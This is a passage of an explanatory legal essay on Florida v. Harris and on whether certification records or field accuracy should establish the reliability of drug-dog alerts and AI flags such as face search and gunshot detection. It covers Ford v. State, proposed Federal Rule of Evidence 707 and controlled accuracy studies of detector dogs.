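# Florida v. Harris and AI flags: certification records or field accuracy as the test of a detector's reliability

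## What Florida v. Harris decided

*Florida v. Harris* is a 2013 United States Supreme Court decision about when a judge should trust a drug-detection dog's alert. An alert is a detector's signal that its target is present; for AI output, the more common word is flag. A Florida sheriff's deputy had searched a truck because his dog signalled the smell of drugs at the driver's door, and the driver, Clayton Harris, argued that the state had never shown the dog to be reliable. Justice Elena Kagan (2013) wrote for all nine justices that good results in training or certification can be reason enough to trust an alert. She added that the defendant may challenge those results, but the state need not produce a log of the dog's performance in the field.

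### The law behind the search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and seizures. Police usually need probable cause for a full search or an arrest. The Supreme Court equates probable cause with a "fair probability" of finding evidence or contraband (things nobody may lawfully possess) or, for an arrest, of guilt. Reasonable suspicion, a lower standard, permits only a brief stop. *A Real Case at SC of US* (2012), an American Inns of Court course packet for Florida lawyers, mentions a 1983 case in which agents held an air passenger's luggage for ninety minutes on reasonable suspicion so that a dog could sniff it. The Supreme Court found that too long.

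Normally a judge decides in advance whether police have probable cause, and issues a warrant. According to *Florida v. Harris* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, police have been free since 1925 to search a vehicle without a warrant if they have probable cause to believe it holds contraband. The Supreme Court also does not treat a dog's sniff around the outside of a lawfully stopped car as a search, so the officer needs no grounds for fetching the dog. Under these two rules, the officer's power to search depends almost entirely on the dog's alert, which allows an officer who could previously only look through the window to open everything in the car.

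A judge reviews the matter only later, at a suppression hearing, a pre-trial hearing on whether the court must exclude evidence from a search or seizure. If police lacked probable cause, the judge will usually exclude what they found, and the prosecution may collapse. Drivers whose cars contain nothing illegal have no evidence to suppress. At oral argument in *Florida v. Clayton Harris* (2012), Kagan remarked that few cases raise the question at all, because the dog has to alert, the officer has to find no drugs, and something else illegal has to turn up.

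### Two alerts on one truck

On 24 June 2006 William Wheetley, a dog handler with the Liberty County Sheriff's Office, pulled Harris over for an expired licence plate. Harris was shaking, breathing fast and unable to sit still, and there was an open can of beer in the cup holder. He refused consent to a search. Wheetley fetched Aldo, a German shepherd trained to detect methamphetamine, marijuana, cocaine, heroin and ecstasy, and walked the dog round the truck. Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* (Verrilli, Breuer and colleagues) describes Aldo's alert as a long sniff, then excitement, then sitting down.

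Wheetley found none of the five drugs, but he found 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches, hydrochloric acid, antifreeze and a coffee filter full of iodine crystals, all ingredients for methamphetamine. Harris admitted after his arrest that he regularly cooked the drug at home and could not go more than a few days without it. Prosecutors charged him with possessing pseudoephedrine for use in making it. About two months later, while Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again for a broken brake light. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, but Wheetley searched the truck and found nothing of interest.

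Harris moved to suppress the evidence from the first stop. At the hearing the state relied on this training history:

| When | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Wheetley, with a different dog | 160-hour narcotics detection course, Dothan police, Alabama |
| 2004 | Aldo, with a different handler | 120-hour course, Apopka police, Florida |
| 2004 | Aldo, with a deputy from Seminole County | One-year certificate from Drug Beat, a private testing company |
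| 2005 or early 2006 | Wheetley and Aldo together | 40-hour refresher course, Dothan police |
| Every week | Wheetley and Aldo together | Four hours of exercises |

(The sources disagree about the refresher. Kagan puts it a year before the search, Verrilli and colleagues only months before. The result does not turn on it.)

In the weekly exercises, Wheetley hid drugs in some vehicles or buildings but not others, and he called Aldo's performance "really good". According to the monthly logs, Aldo always found the hidden drugs and earned the higher of two possible marks on every training day.

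The certificate was weaker because it had expired sixteen months before the search and had never covered Aldo and Wheetley as a team, though Florida law did not require one. Wheetley logged Aldo's alerts on patrol only when an arrest followed, so nobody could work out how many vehicles officers had searched on Aldo's alert without finding anything. Wheetley explained the two alerts on Harris's truck by saying that Harris had probably carried the odour of methamphetamine to the door handle on his hands.

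The trial judge found probable cause and denied the motion. Harris pleaded no contest, keeping his right to appeal, and received 24 months in prison followed by five years of probation. An intermediate court affirmed the ruling without elaboration.

### The Florida Supreme Court's list

In 2011 the Florida Supreme Court reversed. Training and certification, the majority wrote, are "simply not enough" to establish probable cause. In every case that depends on a dog's alert, the state must present:

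- the dog's training and certification records;
- an explanation of what that particular training and certification mean;
- the field record, including any alerts that nothing confirmed;
- evidence of the handler's own experience and training;
- any other objective evidence the officer had about the dog's reliability.

The Florida majority put the most weight on a dog's field record, a log of its alerts in real use and what police found after each. The record might expose two faults that a certificate could hide. The handler might be cueing the dog, which means prompting it to alert, knowingly or not, or the dog might be unable to tell lingering odour from actual drugs. The majority concluded that an officer like Wheetley, who kept no full record, could never have good grounds for thinking his dog reliable. Chief Justice Canady dissented. He would have accepted Aldo's training history as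 sufficient, since Harris had offered no evidence against it.

The Florida majority thought the training records were too thin, in addition to objecting to the missing log. Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised this point in the Supreme Court argument. As she read the Florida opinion, the reports left out whether Aldo ever alerted falsely in training, which a mark of "satisfactory" does not show.

### Illinois v. Gates and the case against checklists

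Kagan's answer starts from the Supreme Court's decision in *Illinois v. Gates*. In 1978 police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter that accused a local couple named Gates of drug dealing and predicted how their next trip to Florida would go. According to the Court's opinion, a detective learned that Lance Gates had flown to West Palm Beach, gone to a room registered to Susan Gates, and driven north at seven the next morning with a woman in a car bearing his licence plate. A judge issued a warrant based on the letter and these observations, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk.

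The Illinois courts suppressed the evidence. They applied a "two-pronged test", under which a tip had to show both how the informant knew what he claimed and why he should be believed. Strength on one prong could not make up for weakness on the other. The Supreme Court reversed in 1983. The justices agreed that the letter by itself proved almost nothing, but the detective had corroborated it with independent evidence, and they saw no reason to judge the two prongs separately. For instance, an informant whose predictions had been unusually accurate might be worth believing even if he didn't say how he knew. The Court replaced the prongs with a test based on the totality of the circumstances, in which the judge weighs all the facts together without a checklist. It also declined to attach a percentage to probable cause.

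Kagan saw the Florida court's list as the two-pronged test again, with more requirements. If one document was missing, the state's case would fail however strong its other proof was. She wondered in passing how the Florida court would treat a rookie dog, which has no field record.

Both sides could use the comparison with informants. The Florida majority had reasoned that if an informant's past accuracy counts, a dog's should too, and *Gates* seems to support that narrow point. But it does not support making the past record compulsory. By oral argument, Harris's own lawyer, Glen Gifford, no longer defended a compulsory list. He told the justices that he did not believe the Constitution requires one, and that the Florida court had meant only that the state must hand over whatever records exist. In the Supreme Court transcript, Justice Stephen Breyer thought the dispute was about the word "must",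 since everyone accepted that a trial judge may look into these things. The Florida opinion did use that word repeatedly, and Kagan took it literally.

### Why the justices preferred controlled tests

Certification relies on controlled tests, in which the testers know where the target is and where it is not. Kagan preferred these tests to field records because that knowledge lets a tester mark an error when a dog alerts at an empty locker and a miss when it walks past one that contains the target. She argued that nobody can do either with confidence on patrol, because officers seldom search a car that drew no alert, and an alert with no find may still be a correct response to an odour.

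Her second reason was that police have an incentive to use accurate dogs, since a bad one wastes their time and exposes them to needless risk. Justice Antonin Scalia had made the same point at oral argument, asking why any department would want an incompetent dog. Gifford replied that an alert supplies probable cause when an officer would otherwise have none, and that the innocent motorist bears the loss of privacy. Both incentives plausibly exist, but the opinion offers no evidence about which is stronger.

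For these two reasons, if a bona fide organisation has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a court can presume that the dog's alert provides probable cause, "subject to any conflicting evidence offered". The same applies to an uncertified dog that has recently and successfully completed a training programme that evaluated its proficiency in finding drugs. This is a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the court draws unless the other side produces evidence against it.

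### The hearing, in order

A hearing on a dog's alert should go much like any other hearing on probable cause, Kagan wrote. The opinion does not number the stages, but they fall into this sequence:

1. The state offers proof from controlled settings that the dog detects drugs reliably. If the defendant does not contest it, the judge should find probable cause.
2. The defendant may attack the certification or training programme itself, arguing that its standards are lax or its methods faulty. He can do this by cross-examining the officer or by calling witnesses of his own, experts included.
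3. He may ask how the dog, or the handler, actually scored in those tests.
4. He may raise their history in the field. It is open to misreading, but it may "sometimes be relevant", and the judge gives it whatever weight seems right.
5. He may challenge the particular alert. Even a dependable dog can go wrong if the officer cued it or if the team was working in unfamiliar conditions.
6. The judge weighs whatever the two sides have put forward and asks whether, on all the facts and with common sense, a reasonably prudent person would have expected to find contraband or evidence by searching.

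"A sniff is up to snuff when it meets that test," she concluded.

This is more than the government wanted to concede. Verrilli and colleagues had urged judges to defer to professional trainers and ask only whether a programme was bona fide, so that hearings did not turn into "mini-trials" on dog training. Kagan's opinion lets the defendant challenge the programme's adequacy, but he has to make that case himself. The fourth step lets him question the handler, but the opinion does not say whether he is entitled to the underlying records. Joseph Palmore, who argued for the federal government, had opposed handing them over routinely.

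### What Harris left uncontested

Harris's trial lawyer focused on the lapsed certificate and the two stops and never challenged Aldo's training. Harris first questioned the training in his Supreme Court briefs. He asked whether it had covered a wide enough range of environments, whether it had included enough blind testing (in which the handler does not know where the drugs are and so cannot cue the dog), and how well Aldo had really scored. Kagan refused to consider these questions because a party cannot raise them for the first time on appeal.

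There were serious doubts about the training record. Verrilli and colleagues defended controlled tests partly on the ground that handlers being evaluated typically do not know where the drugs are hidden. But by his own description, Wheetley had hidden the drugs himself in the weekly exercises, which were the most recent evidence of Aldo's skill. If a lawyer had pointed this out in the trial court, the judge would have had to weigh it. Nobody did, so the justices accepted the training record without questioning it and held it sufficient, with or without the old certificate.

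Harris also argued that both alerts must have been false because Wheetley found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect. Kagan doubted this because Harris cooked and used methamphetamine, and a well-trained dog should respond to the odour he left on a handle. Her more basic objection was that courts do not judge probable cause in hindsight, so the missing drugs cannot prove that Aldo was wrong. For the same reason, the pills and matches Wheetley did find cannot be used as proof that the alerts were reliable.

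Under the ruling, an unchallenged record of recent, successful training is enough, but the justices did not say how good the training has to be. The UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause*, a commentary written the day after, points out that the opinion never explains how to recognise a "bona fide" organisation in a field without regulation or common standards. Florida's lawyer, Gregory Garre, had agreed at the argument that no national standard exists for certification or training. The commentary also quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that the Court had denied there was any particular test for probable cause and "then created a particular test".

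Harris's case ended later in 2013, when the Supreme Court of Florida, in *Harris v. State* (2013), withdrew its earlier opinion and approved the appeal court's decision against him.

### Four measures of a detector

Four terms from statistics clarify much of the disagreement. The detection rate is how often the detector alerts when the target is present, and the false alarm rate is how often it alerts when the target is absent. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The base rate is the share of the people, cars or images examined that have the target.

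A controlled test can measure the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The definition of reliability that Verrilli and colleagues took from a scientific working group on detector dogs covers only those two measures, requiring a high probability of alerting to the target odour and a low probability of alerting to anything else. A field record, if it is complete, is an attempt to measure precision, the share of alerts that are correct. The state had strong evidence of Aldo's detection rate, vague evidence of his false alarm rate and, because of the way Wheetley kept his log, no evidence of his precision. No one discussed the base rate among the cars Wheetley stopped. Yet a "fair probability" that a search will succeed sounds most like a claim about precision, and the Court moved from good test results to fair probability without any calculation. When Sotomayor asked at the argument what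 failure rate would be too high, Garre answered that the Fourth Amendment does not put a number on it.

### Why the question has come back

Police now act on alerts from software as well. Face recognition systems compare a photograph with a database of faces, gunshot detection systems classify sounds picked up by microphones, and weapon detection systems search scans or camera images for guns. Much like Wheetley, an officer who receives one of these alerts cannot check it with his own senses, and often has test results that were not gathered on the street. In its brief in *Harris*, EPIC (2012) warned the justices that body scanners and digital intercept devices raise similar concerns about reliability. Goldberg (2013), in *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry*, a law review article written before the ruling, grouped drug dogs with facial recognition as tools that replace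 an officer's judgement and whose error rates courts can and should quantify, and proposed a minimum percentage for probable cause based on their alerts. The justices adopted a presumption for dogs and set no percentage. A prosecutor with an AI flag and a vendor's certificate can now ask for the same presumption, and the defence has no handler to cross-examine about how the software learned to alert.

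## Establishing what an alert claims and what it must justify

The hearing Kagan described starts with proof that the dog detects drugs reliably. A judge cannot weigh that proof without knowing what the alert is supposed to mean. An alert's claim is the fact that would make the alert correct. When Aldo sat down beside Harris's truck, the claim was that the door handle smelled of one of five drugs. To justify opening the truck, Wheetley also had to infer that there were drugs inside. If Harris had left the smell there with his hands, as Wheetley supposed, Aldo was correct at both stops and the inference was wrong both times.

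Good test scores are evidence for the claim in an alert, but much weaker evidence for what the officer then infers from it. With AI systems, the officer often has to infer a great deal.

### From the claim to a person

When several microphones in a gunshot detection system pick up the same bang, software calculates its position from the small differences in arrival time and classifies the sound as gunfire or something else. A gunfire alert is correct if somebody fired a gun near that spot at that moment, but it doesn't identify the shooter. Suppose an officer arrives four minutes later and finds one man on the pavement. To act against him on the alert alone, the officer has to assume that the shooter stayed and is this man, who might be a neighbour who came out to look. The alert is a good reason to drive there and search the street for shell casings. Before stopping the man, the officer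 should have something that singles him out, such as a witness's description or a visible bulge in his jacket.

Camera-based weapon detection at least points to a particular person. A classifier scores part of an image by its resemblance to the pictures of guns in its training data, and flags it when the score passes a set threshold. The flag is correct if the object is a gun, but an officer looking at the same frame may see at once that it is an umbrella. Even a correct flag may not point to a crime, because many US states let most adults carry a gun in public without a permit. A gun is strong evidence of an offence at a school gate and weak evidence on a street in one of those states, even though the software and its error rates are the same.

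Face search leaves the officer with the most to infer, even though it produces names and so looks like the most direct route to an arrest. An operator submits a photograph, say a still from a shop's security camera, and the software returns a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches from a database. The ranking means only that these faces resemble the one in the still more than the others in the database do. If the man in the photograph is not in the database, the software can return the people who look most like him anyway. A human examiner, not the software, makes the claim that candidate number three is the same man. Someone must then establish that the man in the photograph committed the crime and was not just another customer.

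Automated searches for illegal images produce two sorts of flag, which are easy to confuse. The first is a hash match. A hash is a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one pixel changes the whole string, and two different files almost never share one. Online services compare the hashes of uploaded files with a list of hashes from known child sexual abuse images. A match means that the upload is identical to a listed file, with about as much certainty as any detector offers. Some services use a looser fingerprint that survives resizing, and a match then means a near copy. Neither kind of match shows whether the listed file was judged correctly or who was using the account.

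An image classifier looks for new material that is not on any list. Its flag means that the picture resembles the illegal pictures it learned from. A photograph of a child's rash that a parent took for a doctor might resemble them too. Somebody should already have looked at a file identical to a hash match and judged it illegal, but a picture flagged by a classifier may not have been reviewed by anyone. If a police affidavit mentions only "an automated system", the judge can't tell which kind of system flagged the picture and should ask.

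### The dog that could not tell hemp from marijuana

An alert can also lose its value even if the detector doesn't change. In September 2020 a police officer in Groveland, Florida, stopped a Lyft car for speeding and broken tag lights. The driver refused a search, apparently on the advice of her passenger, Stephon Ford. About a minute later another officer arrived with a dog named Polo, who alerted to the car. In Ford's bag the police found seven mason jars of marijuana, crack cocaine, ecstasy and methamphetamine.

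Polo had a stronger training and certification record than Aldo. He had completed six weeks of initial training and sixteen hours a month after that, and he held an annual certificate. Nobody on appeal questioned his ability to find what he was trained to find. But his handler believed he responded to THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, which is also present in the hemp and medical marijuana that Florida allowed by 2020. Polo also alerted the same way to cannabis, cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine.

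In *Stephon Ford v. State of Florida*, Florida's Fifth District Court of Appeal held that, going forward, such an alert cannot be the only ground for searching a car without a warrant (Edwards, 2025). Chief Judge Edwards treated smell like sight. An officer who relies on something in plain view must find its criminal character "immediately apparent", and the same holds for something in plain smell. When the dog, Polo, alerted, the officers could not know whether he had smelled something illegal or somebody's prescription. The drugs in the bag could not settle the matter afterwards, because *Harris* forbids judging probable cause by what the search turned up.

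In *Baxter v. State* (2024), the Fifth District had already reached this result for an officer's sense of smell, and Edwards saw no reason to treat a dog's differently, since in both cases a human decided to search. Ford's conviction and 68-month sentence still stood because the officers had followed the 2020 precedent. Under the good-faith exception, courts do not exclude evidence that police gathered in reasonable reliance on binding case law that was later overturned.

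Judge Pratt, who joined the opinion, explained how police can keep using the dogs. Trainers can teach a dog to ignore cannabis or to alert to it differently. Failing that, an officer can ask the occupants questions that rule out lawful cannabis. Retraining repairs the inference from an alert to contraband by narrowing what the alert indicates, and questioning does so by adding evidence that the dog cannot supply.

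The reasoning in *Ford* is open to criticism. A fair probability leaves room for innocent explanations, and Edwards did not estimate how often the smell of cannabis in a Florida car comes from a legal source. If that were rare, a judge who followed *Gates* closely could accept the alert even though nobody could rule out hemp. The state had argued something close to this, relying on *Owens v. State* (2021), a decision from Florida's Second District in which a human officer had smelled the marijuana. At the time of *Ford* the two districts disagreed, and the new rule bound only courts in the Fifth. Still, the decision identifies a fault that no certificate would reveal. The legislature had changed the meaning of a correct alert, but an examiner who hid marijuana in one locker and left the others empty would still have marked Polo correct every time, because the test contained no hemp.

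### The Harvard note's four conditions

Legal hemp also weakens the rule that a dog sniff is not a search. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court reasoned that police conduct that reveals only contraband "compromises no legitimate privacy interest", but a dog that alerts to hemp reveals something people may lawfully own.

An unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), had taken the dog cases as a model for software. Its subject was pattern-based data mining, in which a program combs records about everyone for signs of crime without starting from a suspect. The note drew four conditions from the Supreme Court's decisions on dogs:

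1. The program analyses only information that the government obtained lawfully, as a dog may smell the air around a suitcase but may not be led onto a porch to sniff for drugs inside a house.
2. It recognises only illegal activity. A dog passes over perfume and dirty laundry without reporting them, and the program must likewise ignore private but innocent facts.
3. No human sees private information until the program has established probable cause. The agent would then receive an anonymised summary and ask a magistrate for a warrant to see more.
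4. It produces few false positives.

The note conceded that the acceptable false-positive rate was "a minefield" outside its scope, and suggested that courts might tolerate more errors in terrorism cases than in cases about pirated films. It also reported that Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, had found published rates for dogs ranging from 7 to 60 per cent. "False positive" is ambiguous here because it can refer to the false alarm rate or to the share of flags that are wrong. When a program screens millions of people, the false alarm rate can be very low while the share of wrong flags is very high.

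A second difficulty was that a sophisticated program, unlike a dog, might create its own intermediate categories, such as membership of a political group or sexual orientation, on the way to its answer. The note argued that these categories matter less if no human sees them before a highly reliable flag appears. That protects privacy, but it does little for members of such a group, whom the program would flag more often than others. The note also acknowledged that the scheme leaves everyone under a form of surveillance without suspicion, and expressed the hope that people would come to find this as ordinary as the drug dogs in Penn Station.

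The first condition has become harder to meet since 2014. The note assumed that the government could freely analyse most of the information people give to third parties, but in 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to obtain a phone's location records over an extended period.

The second condition is the most revealing when applied to the systems police use today. Hash matching against a list of illegal images comes close to meeting it, since a match exposes almost nothing except a file that nobody may possess. Weapon detection meets it only where carrying a gun is a crime. Face search cannot meet it anywhere, because it identifies people rather than contraband. The argument that a dog sniff is not a Fourth Amendment search therefore does not carry over to face search, whatever a court decides about its accuracy.

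### What the police do next

How good a flag has to be depends on what the police use it for.

| Use of the flag | Legal standard | What somebody must be able to infer from the flag and any other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | None under the Fourth Amendment, if following it up involves no search or seizure | Further enquiry is worth the time |
| Brief stop | Reasonable suspicion | This person may be involved in a crime |
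| Search | Probable cause, and for a home normally a warrant | Evidence or contraband is probably in this place |
| Arrest | Probable cause | This person probably committed a crime |
| Trial exhibit | Rules of evidence | The output is reliable enough for a jury to consider |

"Probably" in the table is short for "with fair probability".

A search and an arrest both require probable cause, but a search needs only a link between the evidence and a place. A dog's alert to a car can therefore be enough without any indication of whose drugs they are. In Ford's case the link to him came later, from a debit card in his name, found in the bag, and from the driver, who had seen him carry the bag in. The search tested the dog's alert and also supplied the evidence for an arrest.

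If officers go straight from a face search's candidate list to an arrest warrant, the arrest is the first check on the match. An error can then put someone in jail overnight, whereas a dog's false alert typically leads to a car search. That is a strong argument for requiring corroboration before an arrest, and calling the face search flag a "lead" does not provide any. If the officer found nothing else before making the arrest, the flag was the grounds for it, and the judge has to assess it as such.

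### The flag as evidence at trial

A drug dog's alert rarely matters to a jury, since the prosecution can show them the drugs. When a gunshot sensor or face search produces a flag, there may be nothing to find, and the prosecutor may want to use the output itself as evidence.

A flag may lawfully lead to a search and still be inadmissible at trial, where the rules are stricter than at a suppression hearing. In *Gates*, the Supreme Court said that standards such as proof by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) have no place in deciding probable cause. At a federal trial, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering expert testimony to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

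Rule 702 has a gap, however, because it governs expert witnesses. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written for the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a face recognition result offered by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to that witness. The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to fill the gap. The original wording, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, and exempted the output of basic scientific instruments.

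The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. According to Furman, some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that unexplained AI output was already reaching courts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some also worried that the rule would encourage parties to do without human experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the response of Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, that "the status quo already allows this".

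In May 2026 the committee revised the draft. It now covers "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof. The accompanying note lists questions for the judge:

- Does the training data represent the population involved in the case?
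- Has anyone validated the system in circumstances similar to the case?
- What records does the system keep, and can anyone reproduce the output?
- Have evaluators independent of the developer tested it, and can they and the opposing party get access to it?
- Has the opposing party received enough information about how and why it works?

The note tells judges to reject the evidence in most cases if nobody can explain how a system reached its result. It allows an exception when an expert can describe how the developer trained the machine and point to validation studies showing a low error rate. This is close to Kagan's treatment of dogs, whose handlers cannot explain how a nose works either. The main difference is that the party offering the AI output would bear the burden of persuading the judge that it is reliable, with the developer's tests open to scrutiny from the start, whereas a defendant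 facing a certified dog has to raise the doubts himself.

The revised rule is not in force and may never be. The committee chose not to publish it for another round of comment, and in June 2026 its parent body, the Standing Committee, sent it back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from LCJ, a civil litigation lobby. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

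Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of his forthcoming article, where he points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If the source were another person, the hearsay rule would generally keep the statement out. Under Bellin's proposal, courts could still admit some AI statements, because the hearsay rules already have a framework for sorting reliable statements from unreliable ones. Furman doubts that hearsay law fits, because it relies on cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. But Bellin's proposal does not depend on cross-examination alone, since the hearsay rules admit many statements whose makers never appear in court.

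Neither reform would change much at the suppression hearing. As its title indicates, the revised Rule 707 concerns evidence presented at trial. Under Rule 104(a), a federal judge deciding whether evidence is admissible is not bound by the evidence rules, except those on privilege. A prosecutor defending a search could still call the officer who ran the system, and a defendant who doubts the system would have to challenge its test results.

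## Reading the controlled tests

After *Harris*, the prosecution usually begins with a certificate or a training record, and the defence may attack the programme behind it or the scores. Lawyers on both sides therefore need to know what happens at a certification trial. Companies that sell detection software also quote test results to courts, and most of the requirements for a fair test of a dog also apply to software.

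### Inside a certification trial

The most detailed public description comes from the Scientific Working Group on Dog and Orthogonal Detector Guidelines (SWGDOG), which published voluntary guidelines between 2004 and 2014. According to SWGDOG's *Substance Detector Dogs* (2007), the organisers hide at least five grams of each drug the dog should find, in places that resemble its normal work, such as cars, rooms and luggage. They set at least three kinds of search and leave some areas blank, with no drugs in them. If the site has no distracting smells, they add some. Beforehand, another certified dog should check that the odour is at the hiding places and nowhere else, because otherwise an evaluator could not tell a false alert from a correct response to drugs that somebody hid there last month. (The check relies on the nose of another certified dog, so it is not fully independent.)

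To pass, the team must find at least 90 per cent of the samples with a false alert rate of no more than 10 per cent. SWGDOG's *General Guidelines* (2006) calculates that rate by dividing the number of false alerts by the number of empty items, meaning those that contain no target. If a dog searches 24 bags, four of which contain a target, and alerts to one of the 20 empty bags, its false alert rate is 5 per cent. In a warehouse nobody can count the empty places, so the limit there is one false alert per search area. A certificate is valid for one year and covers one named dog with one named handler.

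A trial is short, so luck affects the result. A dog that finds only 80 per cent of hidden samples, with each find independent of the others, will find at least nine out of ten about 38 per cent of the time. Given three attempts, it will pass at least once about three times in four. After a failure, SWGDOG requires the team to complete a corrective plan before trying again, which may make the dog better, but a judge who sees only the final certificate cannot tell how many attempts it took.

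No government agency licenses certifiers. SWGDOG asks only that the certifying official not be routinely involved in training the team, and certifiers are free to ignore its guidelines. Certifiers also set different tests. IPCA's *Standards Narcotic Certification* (2018), the rules of one certifying body, requires three vehicles in the vehicle search and at least 20 grams of drug for each find, while SWGDOG's minimum is five grams. Larger amounts generally give off more odour, so a dog that passes at 20 grams may miss five.

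The AAFS Standards Board's draft *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Illicit Drugs* (2025) is stricter in places than the SWGDOG drug-dog guideline it succeeds. A team may make only one error, a miss or a false alert, across all the required searches. Marijuana is optional, which suits states where hemp is legal. The draft states that nobody has validated the training programmes it describes "because there are no validated training programs", and that it collects expert opinion until the research exists. It also warns that a dog team's result alone is not a sufficient basis for charging anyone.

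### Who knows where the drugs are

In a single-blind trial, the evaluator knows where the samples are and how many there are, but the handler does not. In a double-blind trial, nobody present knows. A dog watches its handler, and the handler can watch the evaluator, so an evaluator who slows down near the right locker or lifts a pen too early may unintentionally show the handler where to linger.

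SWGDOG's guidelines require a single-blind search that includes a blank area. To complete the certification, they also require either a double-blind search or a simpler odour recognition test, in which the handler may know how many samples there are. The 2025 draft recommends ("should") but does not require ("shall") that at least one part be double-blind.

Some programmes are looser than this. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Every Drug Dog In Utah Is Unreliable*, a report on a 2020 ruling, describes state certification tests in which the handler knew how many samples the organisers had hidden. A handler who knows the number can stop searching after the last find and never risk a false alert in the remaining area. The expert witness, Dr Cablk, went further than SWGDOG and said that only double-blind testing can demonstrate a dog's reliability, because anyone who knows the hiding places, "even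 the judge", can cue the dog. Wheetley's weekly sessions with Aldo were weaker evidence than any of these, because he had hidden the drugs himself.

### What dogs score in controlled studies

Jezierski and colleagues (2014) ran the largest of the controlled studies here, with 1,219 search trials and 164 Polish police dogs. The dogs pointed to the hidden drug correctly in 87.7 per cent of trials, alerted falsely in 5.3 per cent, and found nothing within ten minutes in the other 7 per cent. They were right 83.2 per cent of the time in rooms, familiar or not, but only 63.5 per cent around the outside of cars and 57.9 per cent inside them. A certificate earned mostly in buildings could therefore overstate a dog's ability at a roadside stop, where most disputes about alerts begin. The dogs also did worse in police examinations than at the end of their training, so scores from practice sessions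 probably overstate their ability.

According to the National Canine Research Council's *Efficacy of drug detection by fully-trained police dogs varies by breed*, a summary and critique of the study, the handlers did not know where the drugs were but the experimenter did, and some of the dogs had not yet passed their first certification. The experimenter's knowledge could inflate the scores, and including uncertified dogs could lower them.

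Rice and Velasco (2023), in *Comparing narcotics detection canine accuracy across breeds*, got nearly perfect results from 34 trained American dogs, most of them Belgian Malinois. According to their results table, 32 dogs found all four hidden drugs and the other two found three, though the text mentions a third dog that missed something. Only two dogs gave a false alert. But every room contained all four drugs, so no team searched a blank room. The training facilities that hosted the tests also supplied the samples, so the dogs may have smelled them before. The researchers did not clean the rooms between dogs, so a later dog could have followed an earlier dog's scent to the right place.

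Their false alert figures also show why a reader should always check the divisor. They compare an 11 per cent false alert rate for German shepherds with 8 per cent in the Polish study, but the two rates measure different things. The 11 per cent is one dog out of nine, whereas the Polish researchers counted false alerts over hundreds of trials.

Working dogs did much worse in a demanding trial. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, tested 56 bomb-dog teams from police forces, government and private companies at an office building, a university and a prison. The trial combined the searches prescribed by the current American standard for explosives dogs with more realistic scenarios. To pass, a team had to find at least 90 per cent of the explosives with no more than 10 per cent false alerts. None of the 54 teams that completed at least one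 full day would have passed. The best team found 88 per cent with 6 per cent false alerts, and 46 teams found less than 70 per cent. In one search of taped-up parcels at the office building, teams found the explosive 5 per cent of the time on the first day and 67 per cent on the second. Many handlers said they did not normally train or certify with closed boxes.

These were bomb dogs, four of the six explosives are hard for trainers to obtain, and some dogs may have tired over long days in the heat. The figures therefore do not give an error rate for drug dogs, but they do suggest that working dogs, even those with certificates from other bodies, can fail a strict test.

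The same study also supports Kagan. Teams that did well in the standard searches generally did well in the realistic ones too. The eight best averaged 79 per cent in the standard searches and 86 per cent in the realistic ones, while the weakest group averaged 25 and 29 per cent. If that holds for drug dogs, a good controlled test can predict performance in the field, as she assumed. It is much less clear that ordinary certificates come from tests this good.

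### Certificates that judges found wanting

Federal trial judges usually accept a certificate, but in six cases between 2014 and 2019 they found serious gaps in the evidence supporting it or in the proof that it existed.

The false alarm rate was the figure most often missing. In *United States v. Keeling* (2017), a judge in Kentucky believed an officer's testimony that his dog had trained on four drugs. But the government gave no details of the training, no evidence of a low false alarm rate and no certificate from a suitable organisation, so it could not rely on the alert. Other evidence justified the search. In *United States v. Diaz* (2018), the government had a certificate from the Alabama Canine Center but no evidence of how often the dog had failed during certification and training. The judge in South Carolina doubted that the dog had alerted at all, and held that even a genuine alert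 would not have been enough without the failure rates.

In *United States v. Garcia* (2014), a case from California, the dog's training scores were middling, the records did not show whether it had ever responded falsely, and the handler confirmed that none of the training was double-blind. An expert who had watched a video of the sniff testified that the handler had cued the dog, and the court believed the expert.

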